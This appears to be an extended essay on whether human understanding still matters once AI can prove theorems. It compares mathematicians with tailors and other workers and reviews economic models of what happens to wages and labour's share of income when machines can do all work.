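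Thurston took more trouble over explanation in his later work on three-dimensional spaces than he had in his work on foliations. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, and seminars spent weeks filling in single passages. If Thurston was right about the difference between the two subjects, understanding had instrumental value, because mathematicians who lacked it didn't produce the next results. But this is one man's recollection of two subjects, and only people could have continued the work on foliations at the time.

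Today a machine might write the missing notes, which would meet Thurston's aim with fewer human explainers. Or it might continue the research itself. The field would then advance even if every graduate student left, and the foliations story would no longer show that progress needs human understanding. In either case, people would still want personal understanding on top of the answers, which a machine can help them reach but can't have for them, and Thurston thought he had underestimated that desire.

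### Hard theorems as evidence of new concepts

David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, objects to how mathematicians measure their own work. He says the proof of his second-best theorem takes only a few pages once the right definitions are in place. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says the hard part was sensing that there should be a theorem of roughly that kind and finding a framework in which it was easy to state. He later used one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture, and his reputation rests on that result. He calls the David who settled the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

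Mathematicians could accept giving credit for theorems because proving a hard theorem was good evidence that somebody had found a new concept. People seldom solve a very hard problem without finding a better way to think about it. Bessis compares the theorem to a cryptographic proof, a certificate that is very difficult to fake. Credit for theorems therefore mostly went to people who had also done the less visible work of finding new concepts.

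AI can break the link between proving a theorem and finding a new idea. Bessis once found that an invention he was proud of was essentially the same as a construction from a distant branch of mathematics, and he suspects that the literature contains a great many such connections that nobody has noticed. A person reads at most a few hundred papers in a career, while a model trains on the whole literature. The model may therefore prove a conjecture by combining ideas that people already had, in which case the theorem is no longer evidence that anyone, human or machine, has found a new one.

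Formal proofs raise a related problem. The company Math Inc produced 200,000 lines of Lean proving Maryna Viazovska's theorems on sphere packing. Alex Kontorovich, quoted in the commentary on Bessis's essay, uses "canonization" for turning code like this into general, reusable library mathematics. He calls it extremely difficult and says it often changes the definitions and sometimes the theorem's statement. But Math Inc already had the credit for being first, so anyone who took on this work would get little reward. Terence Tao has urged mathematicians to put less weight on being first and more on digesting results. In a 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, he said that a theorem should get "its right proof rather than its first proof". Hiring may be slow to follow. Replying to a reader, Bessis said that many mathematicians are happy to value teaching and exposition but still give priority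 to theorem-proving when hiring.

This is a good argument for changing what mathematicians get credit for. To show that human understanding is *needed*, Bessis would also have to show that progress will stall without new concepts and that machines can't create them. The first claim has some support. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who cares most about definitions, says that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought and that they come from working on the right problems. If machines solve those problems without new definitions, people may stop finding them.

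Recent proofs have weakened the claim that machines can't create concepts. In the spring, according to the commentary, Bessis placed AI at about 3 or 4 on a proposed ten-level scale, able to prove technical lemmas but unable to devise definitions. By October a model had written the quasi-Riemann proof, which contains a new sieve, and the Unique Games proof, which uses an unfamiliar recursive code. The sieve and the code both look like new concepts, although it will take time to learn whether they are as useful as Bessis's definitions were. One of his readers objected that machines with a clearer understanding than ours would not need humans at all. If such machines existed, Bessis's argument would support the view that human understanding is good to have, but not that mathematics needs it.

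### Proofs that people can share

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs are special because they offer reasons for belief that don't depend on anyone's testimony. Mathematicians trust each other in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede say that a proof can offer such reasons only if it is intelligible and people can share it.

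A person who checks a formal proof can avoid relying on the author's testimony and still have no idea why the theorem is true, so formal proof separates two things that this argument joins. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and checked that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. He had to trust Lean and his own tools, but he didn't have to take OpenAI's word for it.

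De Toffoli and Duede can answer that trusting a program is a kind of testimony. That is a reasonable point about knowledge, but it has little effect on what mathematicians do next. If only an intelligible argument counts as a proof, the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved on the day it was certified, but number theorists could start using it that evening. The lack of intelligibility may also be partly an accident of how Alpöge worked. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge has said most of the proof is probably unnecessary.

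In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean doing what mathematicians want proofs to do. Correctness isn't sufficient because a correct proof may establish something trivial or be impossible for any person to follow. To show that it isn't necessary, they point to mistakes that turned out to be fruitful.

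Their best example is Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895, which founded algebraic topology and was full of errors. Poincaré made a false claim about which three-dimensional spaces are spheres, and working out why it was false led him to the Poincaré conjecture. Work that grew out of the conjecture has earned three Fields Medals, plus a fourth and a $1 million prize that the winner declined. The mistake was useful because people could follow Poincaré's reasoning and see where it failed. They could not have learned as much from an error in code that nobody could read. This supports the instrumental value of understanding, although a machine might learn from the same mistake.

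The case against unreadable proofs is weaker. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that just knowing a theorem is true can help mathematicians prove others. An unintelligible proof can therefore contribute to later mathematics, even if it lacks much of what mathematicians want from a proof.

They also consider the obvious answer, an AI that produces interesting definitions and conjectures and then writes readable proofs. One worry is that such a system would learn what mathematicians find interesting today and fall behind as their interests changed, but they accept that continuing human feedback could deal with this. They still object that the machine would state and prove theorems for the wrong reasons, outside the social activity in which people build on each other's ideas. They call its text "essentially sterile" and credit any contribution to the mathematician who reads it.

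By Avigad's standard, which looks at the abilities people gain, it is hard to defend the view that a machine's paper does less for mathematics than an identical paper by a person. If two students learn to solve the same new problems, one from the person's paper and the other from the machine's, they have gained the same abilities. Weatherall and Wolfson can still value the person's paper more because of where it came from, as somebody might value a letter from a friend. But the difference in origin doesn't show that the student who read the machine's paper will produce less mathematics.

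### How concepts may change

All three replies assume that people and machines will go on working with roughly the same concepts. Venkatesh doubts this. He compares his own solution to an olympiad problem with the one found by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* stops changing once *n* is large, and the answer is that both must be 1.

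Venkatesh began, as a number theorist usually would, with remainders after division by a prime. Much of school algebra, including division, still works on these remainders, so he could use familiar methods. After some work he saw that primes dividing *ab* + 1 would cause trouble. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by *ab* + 1, which usually isn't prime. Those remainders are harder for a person to handle because division can fail, but there is no particular reason they should be harder for a machine.

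Venkatesh sees concepts partly as a way to fit large arguments into limited human minds. Machines can also save people thought, so they compete with concepts. He once helped build an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but he and his co-author wouldn't have built it if a machine could have given them the answer.

An episode from number theory suggests what mathematicians might lose when computers save them the labour of calculating. The nineteenth-century mathematician Heinrich Weber worked with a set of functions that his successors mostly replaced with a single, more elegant one. Weber's functions were easier to calculate with by hand. Venkatesh gives a case where they lead to an equation with no coefficient larger than 2, while the more elegant function leads to one with a 15-digit coefficient. With a modern computer, Weber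 would have had little reason to care about this difference. But in 1952 Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, used the relations between Weber's functions to solve a problem of Gauss's that had nothing to do with saving labour. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death, perhaps partly because Weber's style had gone out of fashion.

Human limits led people to develop a concept that proved useful in a way nobody had planned. This is some evidence that human understanding has instrumental value that is hard to predict, though it can't show that a machine would have missed the solution. Mathematicians also found other proofs of the same result.

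Venkatesh thinks machines could cause mathematical language to be rewritten so thoroughly that mathematicians of today and of the near future would barely understand each other. Something milder has already happened several times. In the twentieth century, successive generations of algebraists restated the same theorems in such different terms that some could no longer easily read their predecessors. But people did that rewriting, and they chose concepts that people could learn. With machines involved, the choice may depend partly on what works well for machines. McCune used the theorem prover OTTER to define a group with a single axiom instead of the usual several. The definition is correct, but Venkatesh says he could never use it in a course.

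If definitions move in that direction, people will find it harder to tell whether a theorem answers their question, and Lean can't check that. An AI could explain the definitions and suggest questions, perhaps with a good sense of what mathematicians would enjoy, but a person would still have to understand a question to say whether it was the one they cared about. That requires understanding the statement but not the proof, which is far less understanding than Thurston hoped mathematics would produce.

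## Whether the argument carries over from proof to production

If a machine can make a tailor's shirts, the tailor seems to be in the same position as a mathematician whose theorems a machine can prove. The mathematicians' reply to the output argument might then defend the tailor too. The two positions are alike in some ways, but they also have important differences, which don't all favour the same side.

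### Matching the parts

In the analogy, a theorem corresponds to a good or service, and its proof to the process that produces it. The mathematician corresponds to the worker, and the mathematician's understanding to the worker's skill, or simply to taking part in the work.

Theorems and shirts are fairly similar as outputs, because anyone can cite a theorem without reading its proof, just as anyone can wear a shirt without knowing how to sew. But one proof is enough for everybody, while shirts wear out and each person needs several. Once a machine has proved a theorem, the mathematician has to look for another problem. The tailor has a different difficulty, because people still need more shirts but the machine will make those too.

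Proofs differ from production processes in that mathematicians publish them, and many readers find them more interesting than the results. A clothing firm sells the shirt and keeps the process in the factory.

Mathematicians and tailors both need an income, and both may take pride in their work. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) notes that many people see paid work as a source of meaning as well as income, though people use "meaning" inconsistently, for anything from a sense of purpose to self-fulfilment.

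The analogy between proof and production is weakest where it matches understanding with skill. A person can understand a theorem by studying a readable proof that a machine found, but nobody learns to sew by wearing a shirt. Tailors have to keep sewing to keep their skill, whether or not anyone needs the shirts.

### Four differences

Mathematicians often want a theorem for the insight that comes with it, as Thurston argued, but people buy most goods to use them. The premise that people want only the output is therefore closer to true for shirts than for theorems, though there are exceptions, such as the couple who care which potter made their bowls. So a reply that depends on denying this premise will usually be weaker for factory work than for mathematics.

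Lean can easily check a formal proof, however strange the machine's methods were. Few other outputs can be checked in a similar way, which favours the workers because it leaves more of the checking to people. Even in mathematics, people still have some checking to do. Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, describes how Buzzard and two colleagues wrote Peter Scholze's definition of perfectoid spaces in Lean. It took thousands of lines of code, and they had to read both the code and Scholze's paper closely to make sure the two matched.

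Software is an intermediate case. The US National Security Agency funded early work on formal verification because the military worried that a real program might not match its mathematical model of security. A legal opinion or a night of nursing care has no such model to check against. This makes it harder to establish that a machine does these jobs reliably, so somebody may have to keep paying people who can judge the results.

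A formal check also covers only one proof at a time. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Math after AI* that nobody could quickly verify that a research community of machines was as valuable as a human one, because the uses of basic science take a long time to appear and are hard to predict. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a military use for number theory or relativity. Public-key cryptography now uses number theory, and satellite navigation relies on relativity.

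Mathematicians and tailors are also paid differently. The price of a shirt has to cover its maker's wages, but theorems have hardly ever had a price. Barak recalls that Archimedes advised a king and the Medici family supported Galileo, while Fermat practised law and Newton worked at the Royal Mint. States began paying for pure research only in the seventeenth century. Universities today largely let other mathematicians judge the value of a colleague's work, so cheap machine proofs don't automatically lower a professor's salary the way cheap machine-made shirts lower what a tailor can charge. A clothing firm that kept employing tailors out of goodwill would probably lose customers to one that didn't.

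Loss of income is a much larger problem in production than in mathematics. When a machine proves a theorem first, a tenured mathematician may lose a life's ambition but usually keeps the salary, though a doctoral student may lose a career as well. A tailor who loses a job loses an income. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that if production no longer depends on human labour, wages will stop being a reliable way to distribute claims on what the economy produces.

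### A shirt, a lesson and a theorem

Suppose a factory sells a cotton shirt for £10, and a tailor needs £4 of cloth and four hours to make one just as good. To match the price, the tailor has to work for £1.50 an hour. The buyer can test the shirt by trying it on and washing it, without knowing anything about looms. For this buyer the output argument is nearly sound, although somebody must still understand the machinery well enough to repair it. The tailor may enjoy cutting cloth as much as ever and can still do it in the evenings, but can no longer make a living from it.

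A lesson on fractions is a different kind of product because its output is the pupil's understanding. A machine may explain fractions better than any teacher, but it can't do the pupil's learning. So the output argument fails for the pupil, though it may still hold for the teacher. The quality of the lesson is also hard to check. A test soon afterwards shows whether the pupil can add a half and a third, but it may take years to find out whether the lesson left the pupil keen on mathematics or afraid of it.

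The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after technology has solved humanity's practical problems. As the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes it in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Bostrom imagines a robot that is better than the parents at teaching their child to read and never loses patience. Parents who loved their child might then have to let the robot do the teaching. Lederman isn't sure this is right. Many of the needs involved in care are small, and he thinks the value people get from helping each other may outweigh the robot's better performance.

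A theorem proved in 2010 shows that any Rubik's Cube position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. By Ochigame's account, the proof reduced about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions to a smaller set of cases, and searching them took the equivalent of 35 years on a desktop computer of the time. A person can follow the strategy and read the program, but the search gives no simple reason why the answer is 20 and not 21, so it will probably disappoint anyone who wanted more than the number. People still race to solve cubes by hand, usually in far more than 20 moves, and they don't do it because they need a solved cube.

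### Purposes besides output

Goldreich generalizes the reply that people have other purposes. He thinks the debate about replacing mathematicians rests on seeing humans as machines that perform tasks for someone else's benefit, and he asks whose. He considers helping people understand theorems an aim, and using people to prove them only a means. A machine that proves theorems better therefore takes over the proving without changing that aim.

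This principle gives weaker support to the tailor's work. A shirt serves the person who wears it, and cheaper shirts serve that person better, so somebody who treats humans as the aim has a reason to welcome the factory. To defend the tailor's work, they would have to add that sewing is good for the tailor, and many jobs are not good for the people who do them.

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected that most people would have to decide what to do once they no longer needed to work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the more advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, which requires growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought people's absolute needs could then be met, though not their desire to outdo their neighbours. He called the struggle for subsistence humanity's "traditional purpose"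 and feared a general nervous breakdown when it ended. As evidence, he pointed to the rich of his day, because he thought most of them had used their leisure badly. He still hoped that people would learn to value ends above means, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week might, for a long time, satisfy their need to work.

Keynes had less to say about how everyone would get an income. He wanted people to share the remaining work as widely as possible. But if the working week falls from 45 hours to 15, hourly pay has to triple to keep weekly pay the same, and rise 24-fold for wages alone to make people eight times better off. That might happen if machines made the remaining human work far more valuable, but if they mostly replaced it, people would need another source of income.

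In *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue first published in 1978, the philosopher Bernard Suits (2014) considers a world where no work is necessary. He defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and makes games central to the ideal human life. Carlson and Bolt's *Grasshopper Theology* gives his fuller definition, in which a game has a goal and rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. Players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible. A runner who cut across the grass would reach the finish sooner but would not be running the race.

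Once machines can do everything, the definition counts a great deal of work as games. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, explains that the machines in Suits's Utopia respond to people's thoughts and grant any material wish. Anyone who fixed a sink, built a house or did scientific research there would be choosing a slower method for its own sake, so all of these would be games, and the builder would be in the same position as the mathematician.

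Somebody who refuses to look at a machine's proof and searches for another is playing a game by Suits's definition, but studying the machine's proof in order to understand it may not be a game. The effort is part of gaining the understanding, so it isn't an unnecessary obstacle. The same is true of learning to sew, because people who want the skill have to practise even if a machine can supply the shirt.

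Suits's claim that games are the ideal of existence is much more disputed than his definition. Carlson and Bolt think he never gave enough reason to rank games above other things people do for their own sake, such as reading a novel. Yorke points out that Suits urged people to start inventing better games now, which suggests he doubted that jobs like fixing the sink would be enough to prevent boredom. Yorke also argues that people today cannot know what those games would be like. But the reply to the output argument depends only on the more modest claim that an activity can be worth doing when nobody needs its result.

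John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, uses Suits's ideas to argue that people should welcome the end of work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher 2019) defines work as activity done for economic reward. Danaher accepts that many people enjoy their jobs, but thinks the system of employment is bad for most workers and getting worse. In his view, it makes sense for each person to take a job, but these choices together produce insecurity, domination by employers and work that takes over people's lives.

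Danaher recognises that automation powerful enough to end unpleasant work would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives meaning. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he proposed that people integrate with the technology. Two years later he thought this was a gamble, and that if it succeeded, it might draw people back into work. He now recommended leaving goals like discovery and the relief of suffering mostly to machines and spending life on family, friends and games, including crafts. Nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand, and Danaher thinks craftspeople could concentrate better on their craft if they didn't have to earn money from it.

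His example of driverless cars shows when taking part can become wrong. If the cars are safer, people who insist on driving put others at risk for the sake of their own involvement. A surgeon who insists on operating when a machine would do it more safely puts patients at risk in the same way. A mathematician who insists on finding a proof unaided harms nobody, since anyone who needs the theorem can use the machine's proof. This limits the reply about purposes much more in production than in mathematics, because other people so often depend on the output.

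Barak also values human activity for its own sake, and says that number theory would be beautiful even without cryptography. But he also wants people to keep learning so that humans stay in control of their destiny, and he thinks an educated society will matter more for this as AI systems become more powerful. This argument does carry over to production, because people have little control over a power station if none of them can judge what the machines running it are doing. It doesn't settle how many people must understand, or whether their teachers must be human. Barak expects AI to help by compressing its findings into ideas people can grasp, much as undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics.

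### Discovery as a scarce good

Lederman considers the worry that if machines make all the discoveries, people can no longer lead lives of discovery. Only one person or group can be the first to discover an idea, just as only one expedition could be the first to reach the South Pole. Robert Falcon Scott was devastated to arrive a month after Roald Amundsen's expedition, which got there in December 1911. If discovery is valuable in itself, humanity might never recover from losing it. This worry applies to theorems but not to shirts, because people can still sew shirts when factories make them too.

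Lederman eventually rejects this as a reason to think the future would be worse. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would seem no less good, because his discovery still saved a great many people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, including the discoverer's joy and the understanding itself.

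The example differs from the mathematician's situation because the alien never told anyone on Earth, so people still needed Fleming. If a machine's proof is public, a person who finds the same proof a year later gives others much less. The joy and the understanding remain, but they mainly benefit the person who found the proof.

Lederman thinks that service, meaning the meeting of other people's significant needs, is good in itself, so a world that no longer needed it would lose something. But he believes that love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for the loss, and that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it left nobody to rescue. He still feels a personal grief, which he compares to mourning the dying dialects of the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. People there can miss the old way of life without wanting to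 return to a time when meals were less certain. He was trained to produce knowledge, and takes little comfort in the thought of only acquiring it.

Jason Polak, one of Lederman's readers, objected to the comparison between intellectual work and sport. Polak argued that people watch the high jump to see a human jump, but want the final product from intellectual creations. Lederman replied that people might come to value different things. If mathematicians' values changed in this way, they might find understanding satisfying even when a machine had made the discovery. But they could earn a living from understanding only if other people also became willing to pay for it.

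### Whether anyone will pay

The reply about purposes shows that human activity can be worthwhile after machines take over the output, but not that anyone will be paid for it. An activity may be worthwhile because it is good for the person doing it. To earn a wage from it, that person needs an employer or funder who wants a human to do the work enough to pay more than a machine would cost.

The distinction came up in August 2026, when Archer (2026), a retired statistician, answered a despairing essay by Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student in mathematics. Hampshire had argued that learning and proving matter as much as the result. Archer agreed, and gave the example of his own piano practice. He loves working at Bach's inventions, though nobody else will hear him and he would rather listen to Glenn Gould play them. He expected Hampshire to object that this was a hobby, and quoted Hampshire's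 remark that "Mathematicians are paid to prove theorems". Archer answered that people will need to understand what AI is proving, and that he couldn't imagine how they would do so without mathematicians. This is a claim that the work is needed, not just enjoyable, and it might persuade an employer if it is true.

In his 2017 paper, Danaher deliberately sets aside how society would share the gains from automation. In the later chapter, he says that people without work could pursue their own idea of a good life only if they weren't left destitute. His case therefore depends on a basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work, or on something similar. In an essay for IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, he accepts that games would not provide an income in a world without work.

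A basic income would replace the wage, but not necessarily the other things a job provides. Ruan separates the loss of paid tasks from the loss of valued human roles, and notes that work also gives people status, social contact and a structure for their time. A choir or a football club can provide some of these without paying its members.

Even necessary work can go without proper reward. Ochigame expected automation to change mathematical labour rather than simply abolish it, and thought people would have to explain machine-made proofs. Many existing tools for explaining AI turn a statistical model into a series of logical steps, so they are little help with a proof, which already has that form and can still be hard to understand. But Ochigame couldn't say whether mathematicians would properly value this explanatory work once it no longer came with credit for the theorem. Mathematicians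 already had no consistent way of rewarding people who put known theorems into code.

In 1988, the planners of a detector at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center agreed on rules that made physicists authors of all its physics papers and excluded engineers from most of them. Ochigame feared that mathematics might develop similar hierarchies, and that institutions with the most computing power would gain an advantage in finding theorems. The proposed remedy was to give less credit for being first and more for the gradual, collective work behind a result.

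When Ochigame wrote this in 2023, no important theorem was known to have come from a largely automated search, and human explainers seemed likely to remain essential until better tools appeared. In 2026 AI systems proved important theorems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, and also began to draft explanations, as in Rubinstein's work on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians who hope to make a living by explaining machine proofs may therefore have to compete with machines for that work too.

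## Economic models of wages when machines can do all work

If a mathematician competes with a machine to explain proofs, the machine's cost limits what anyone will pay the mathematician. Economists have studied what would happen to pay if machines could do every job, which would put every worker in this position. They call such technology artificial general intelligence (AGI). In most of their models, people end up with a very small share of total income. Depending on the model, wages rise, stay level or fall below what a person needs to live on.

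### What an hour of work is worth in compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that people eventually learn how to do every kind of economically useful work with compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Compute is still scarce at any moment, so using it has an opportunity cost. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute and assumes that AI can control whatever machines the job needs.

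He also supposes that enough extra compute could make up for the lack of a human touch in a job like therapy. In *Discussion*, a published comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could do the same in sport, where spectators care about human struggle. They add that this exception may not matter much for growth, because the economy could still expand without limit if machines did enough of the other work.

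Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy that keeps growing must keep expanding its bottleneck work, or the price of that work will rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and possibly academic economics as examples. People might be sorry to have fewer restaurants, but the economy could still grow.

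He argues that machines will end up doing every kind of bottleneck work. If only people maintained power stations, the amount of maintenance would stay roughly fixed, because the number of people is limited, while compute expanded the rest of the economy. An extra hour of maintenance would become more and more valuable, until it was worth more than anything else firms could produce with the compute needed to do that hour's work. Firms would then move compute into maintenance. People could still work there, but alongside machines. The value of an extra hour of supplementary work need not rise that far, so machines may never take it over.

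Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, an hour of human work is interchangeable with a certain amount of compute. Say that replacing one hour takes *a* units. A person who works for an hour frees those *a* units for use elsewhere, so *H* hours of work add as much to the economy as *aH* extra units of compute. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. If *Q* is the amount of compute and each unit yields *A* of output, total output is

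*A*(*Q* + *aH*)

Today people and machines mostly multiply each other's output, as a driver and a lorry do, since neither delivers much alone. In this formula their contributions add up instead. The full model has many skills, each with its own value of *a*, and people do whichever of their possible tasks would take the most compute to replace. The formula for output also has a term for workers whose best job is supplementary work that machines don't do.

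As with the letters and contracts earlier, an employer will pay a worker no more than the price of a replacement, here *A* × *a* an hour. If an employer paid less, a rival could offer the worker slightly more and still profit, so in a competitive market the wage settles at *A* × *a*. It stays above zero even if the machine does the job better, because the compute that would replace the worker has other uses.

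This simplified example uses invented numbers. Each unit of compute yields £1 of output, replacing an hour of work takes 20 units (*a*), and people work 100 hours in total (*H*). Compute starts at *aH*, or 2,000 units, then grows to 9 times and later 99 times that amount.

| Compute (*Q*) | Total output | Hourly wage | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 units | £4,000 | £20 | £2,000 | 50% |
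| 18,000 units | £20,000 | £20 | £2,000 | 10% |
| 198,000 units | £200,000 | £20 | £2,000 | 1% |

The workers earn exactly as much at the end as at the beginning. But if half of them stopped working, output would fall by 25% at the beginning and by only 0.5% at the end. This is what Restrepo means by his title, and he regards it as a loss because work has given people the sense that others depend on them. The real proportions could become far more extreme. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Ten billion brains would perform at most 10^28.

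Better algorithms reduce *a* without necessarily cutting wages. If algorithms improve equally at everything, each unit of compute also produces more, so *A* rises as fast as *a* falls and the wage doesn't change. A worker loses when machines improve faster at that worker's job than at other jobs. Mathematicians may be in this position. By the rough estimate of computing costs for OpenAI's October release, each result cost at most about $11,000, even counting the failed attempts at the same rate as the successful ones. Someone who wanted only the result would have no reason to pay a mathematician more than that to find it.

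Machines may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Restrepo, AI won't take over most human work because most of it isn't important enough to bother replacing, but the paper raises this only as an "intriguing possibility". If all work turned out to be bottleneck work, machines would do some of every job. People also don't earn more in the jobs that machines leave to them. In the model, firms leave a job to people when so many are available to do it that they cost less than the compute. If waiters' wages rose above the cost of replacing them, restaurants would switch to machines.

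Long before machines can do everything, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as an imperfect substitute for workers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can swap one for the other. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. At the paper's baseline value of 2, a 10% increase in AI raises wages and reduces the labour share by about 1% of its previous level.

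Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also conclude that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But people still did much of the work in those economies, so the estimates can't show what would happen to wages if machines could do all of it.

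### Why a job may not provide a living

The principle of comparative advantage doesn't imply that people should keep some of the bottleneck work for themselves, though it may seem to. The earlier example shows why. In it, a machine handles 20 contracts or 40 letters an hour, and a person handles one contract or 10 letters. Suppose both work eight hours a day in an office where each client needs one letter and two contracts.

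With one machine, the person answers 80 letters a day, the machine drafts 160 contracts and the office serves 80 clients. Now suppose the office has 100 machines. If the person still answers all the letters, the office can still serve only 80 clients. If the machines answer letters too, it can serve 6,416 clients, or 6,400 without the person. The person adds 16 clients a day, as many as one machine could serve in two hours. The person also added 16 when there was only one machine, but those 16 clients have fallen from a fifth of the business to a quarter of one per cent.

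Restrepo points out that this is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. The smaller country can still specialise, as the person in the office does.

The person can live on serving 16 clients a day only if the value of that work buys what they need. At £5 per client, the day's work is worth £80, which is enough for somebody who needs £60 a day. If the value falls to 50p per client while food and rent cost the same, the day's work is worth £8, which is far too little.

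Comparative advantage protects employment only if machine time is scarce enough to have a price and wages are free to fall. A minimum wage of £5 an hour would end the job once the day's work was worth only £8. The space, supervision and mistakes involved in employing the person must also cost less than the machine time saved. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, Fradkin doubted this would hold in an automated chip factory, where he couldn't see how a human worker would add anything on balance.

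Even if all these conditions hold, they don't guarantee a living wage. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) notes that a person willing to work for nothing can always find a job. Comparative advantage shows that people gain from trading with machines, but it doesn't set a minimum for that gain.

### When land is scarce

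Barnett's main argument concerns things that nobody can make more of, such as land. An exact copy of the Earth would double the world's output, so constant returns to scale are a reasonable assumption if everything can double. But if the number of workers and machines doubles while the amount of land stays the same, output rises without doubling.

The earlier example can include land if output is proportional to (*Q* + *aH*)^0.7 instead of to *Q* + *aH*. Landowners then receive 30% of income. If the total in the brackets grows tenfold, output and landowners' income both grow about fivefold, because 10^0.7 is roughly 5. The wage halves, from £20 to £10. Another tenfold increase would cut the wage to £5.

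The wage would stay at £20 only if productivity doubled with each tenfold increase. Productivity would then need to grow by about 1.4% a year if a tenfold increase took fifty years, or 7.2% a year if it took ten.

Barnett thinks productivity might well grow fast enough to keep wages from falling for many years, since AI would speed up research. But he also describes how wages could fall soon. The supply of computing hardware routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking. Digital workers might therefore multiply faster than the buildings, roads and equipment they need, and each additional worker, human or not, would then produce less.

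He argues that productivity growth has to end eventually. Growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the workforce shrank. In a world with AGI, the lower limit on wages would be the cost of running a machine, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Machines' use of land might also raise its price until people couldn't afford food.

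Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These figures are his own judgements, not results of the model. His argument about physical limits gives them little support, since he believes technology is still far from those limits. For wages to collapse within a century, machines would have to multiply faster than productivity growth could offset, which is possible but much less certain than the eventual end of growth.

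Restrepo is more hopeful and argues that total wages in an AGI economy can't be lower than they were before AGI. If they were, workers could set up a zone without AGI and go back to producing what they used to. He accepts that this argument fails if the workers need other scarce resources, because they would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Benzell makes the same objection with the example of people who go to the forest for wood and find that the AI has already taken it.

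Restrepo replies that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. That would benefit a farmer who owns the farm, but not a tenant.

### A race between automation and investment

Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one with no compute at all, but workers today already use many machines. Thompson and colleagues therefore doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model in which it might not.

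Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. At first, automation raises wages because plentiful capital takes over some tasks, output grows, and the tasks that only people can do become more valuable. But displaced workers also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and eventually this outweighs the gains and wages fall. Investment pushes wages back up by giving the economy more machines for each worker. Korinek and Suh call the result a race between automation and capital accumulation.

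If automation advances far enough, labour is no longer scarce and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. Output is then *A* times the sum of capital and labour, which is Restrepo's formula with each worker counting as one unit. In this model the wage is *A* both when machines can do nothing and when they can do everything, but it can be much higher in between. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage starts at about 1.4, which represents the present, and is 0.5 after full automation. Workers could therefore lose almost two-thirds of what they earn now, even if they would be no worse off than in a world without automation.

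They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
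| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

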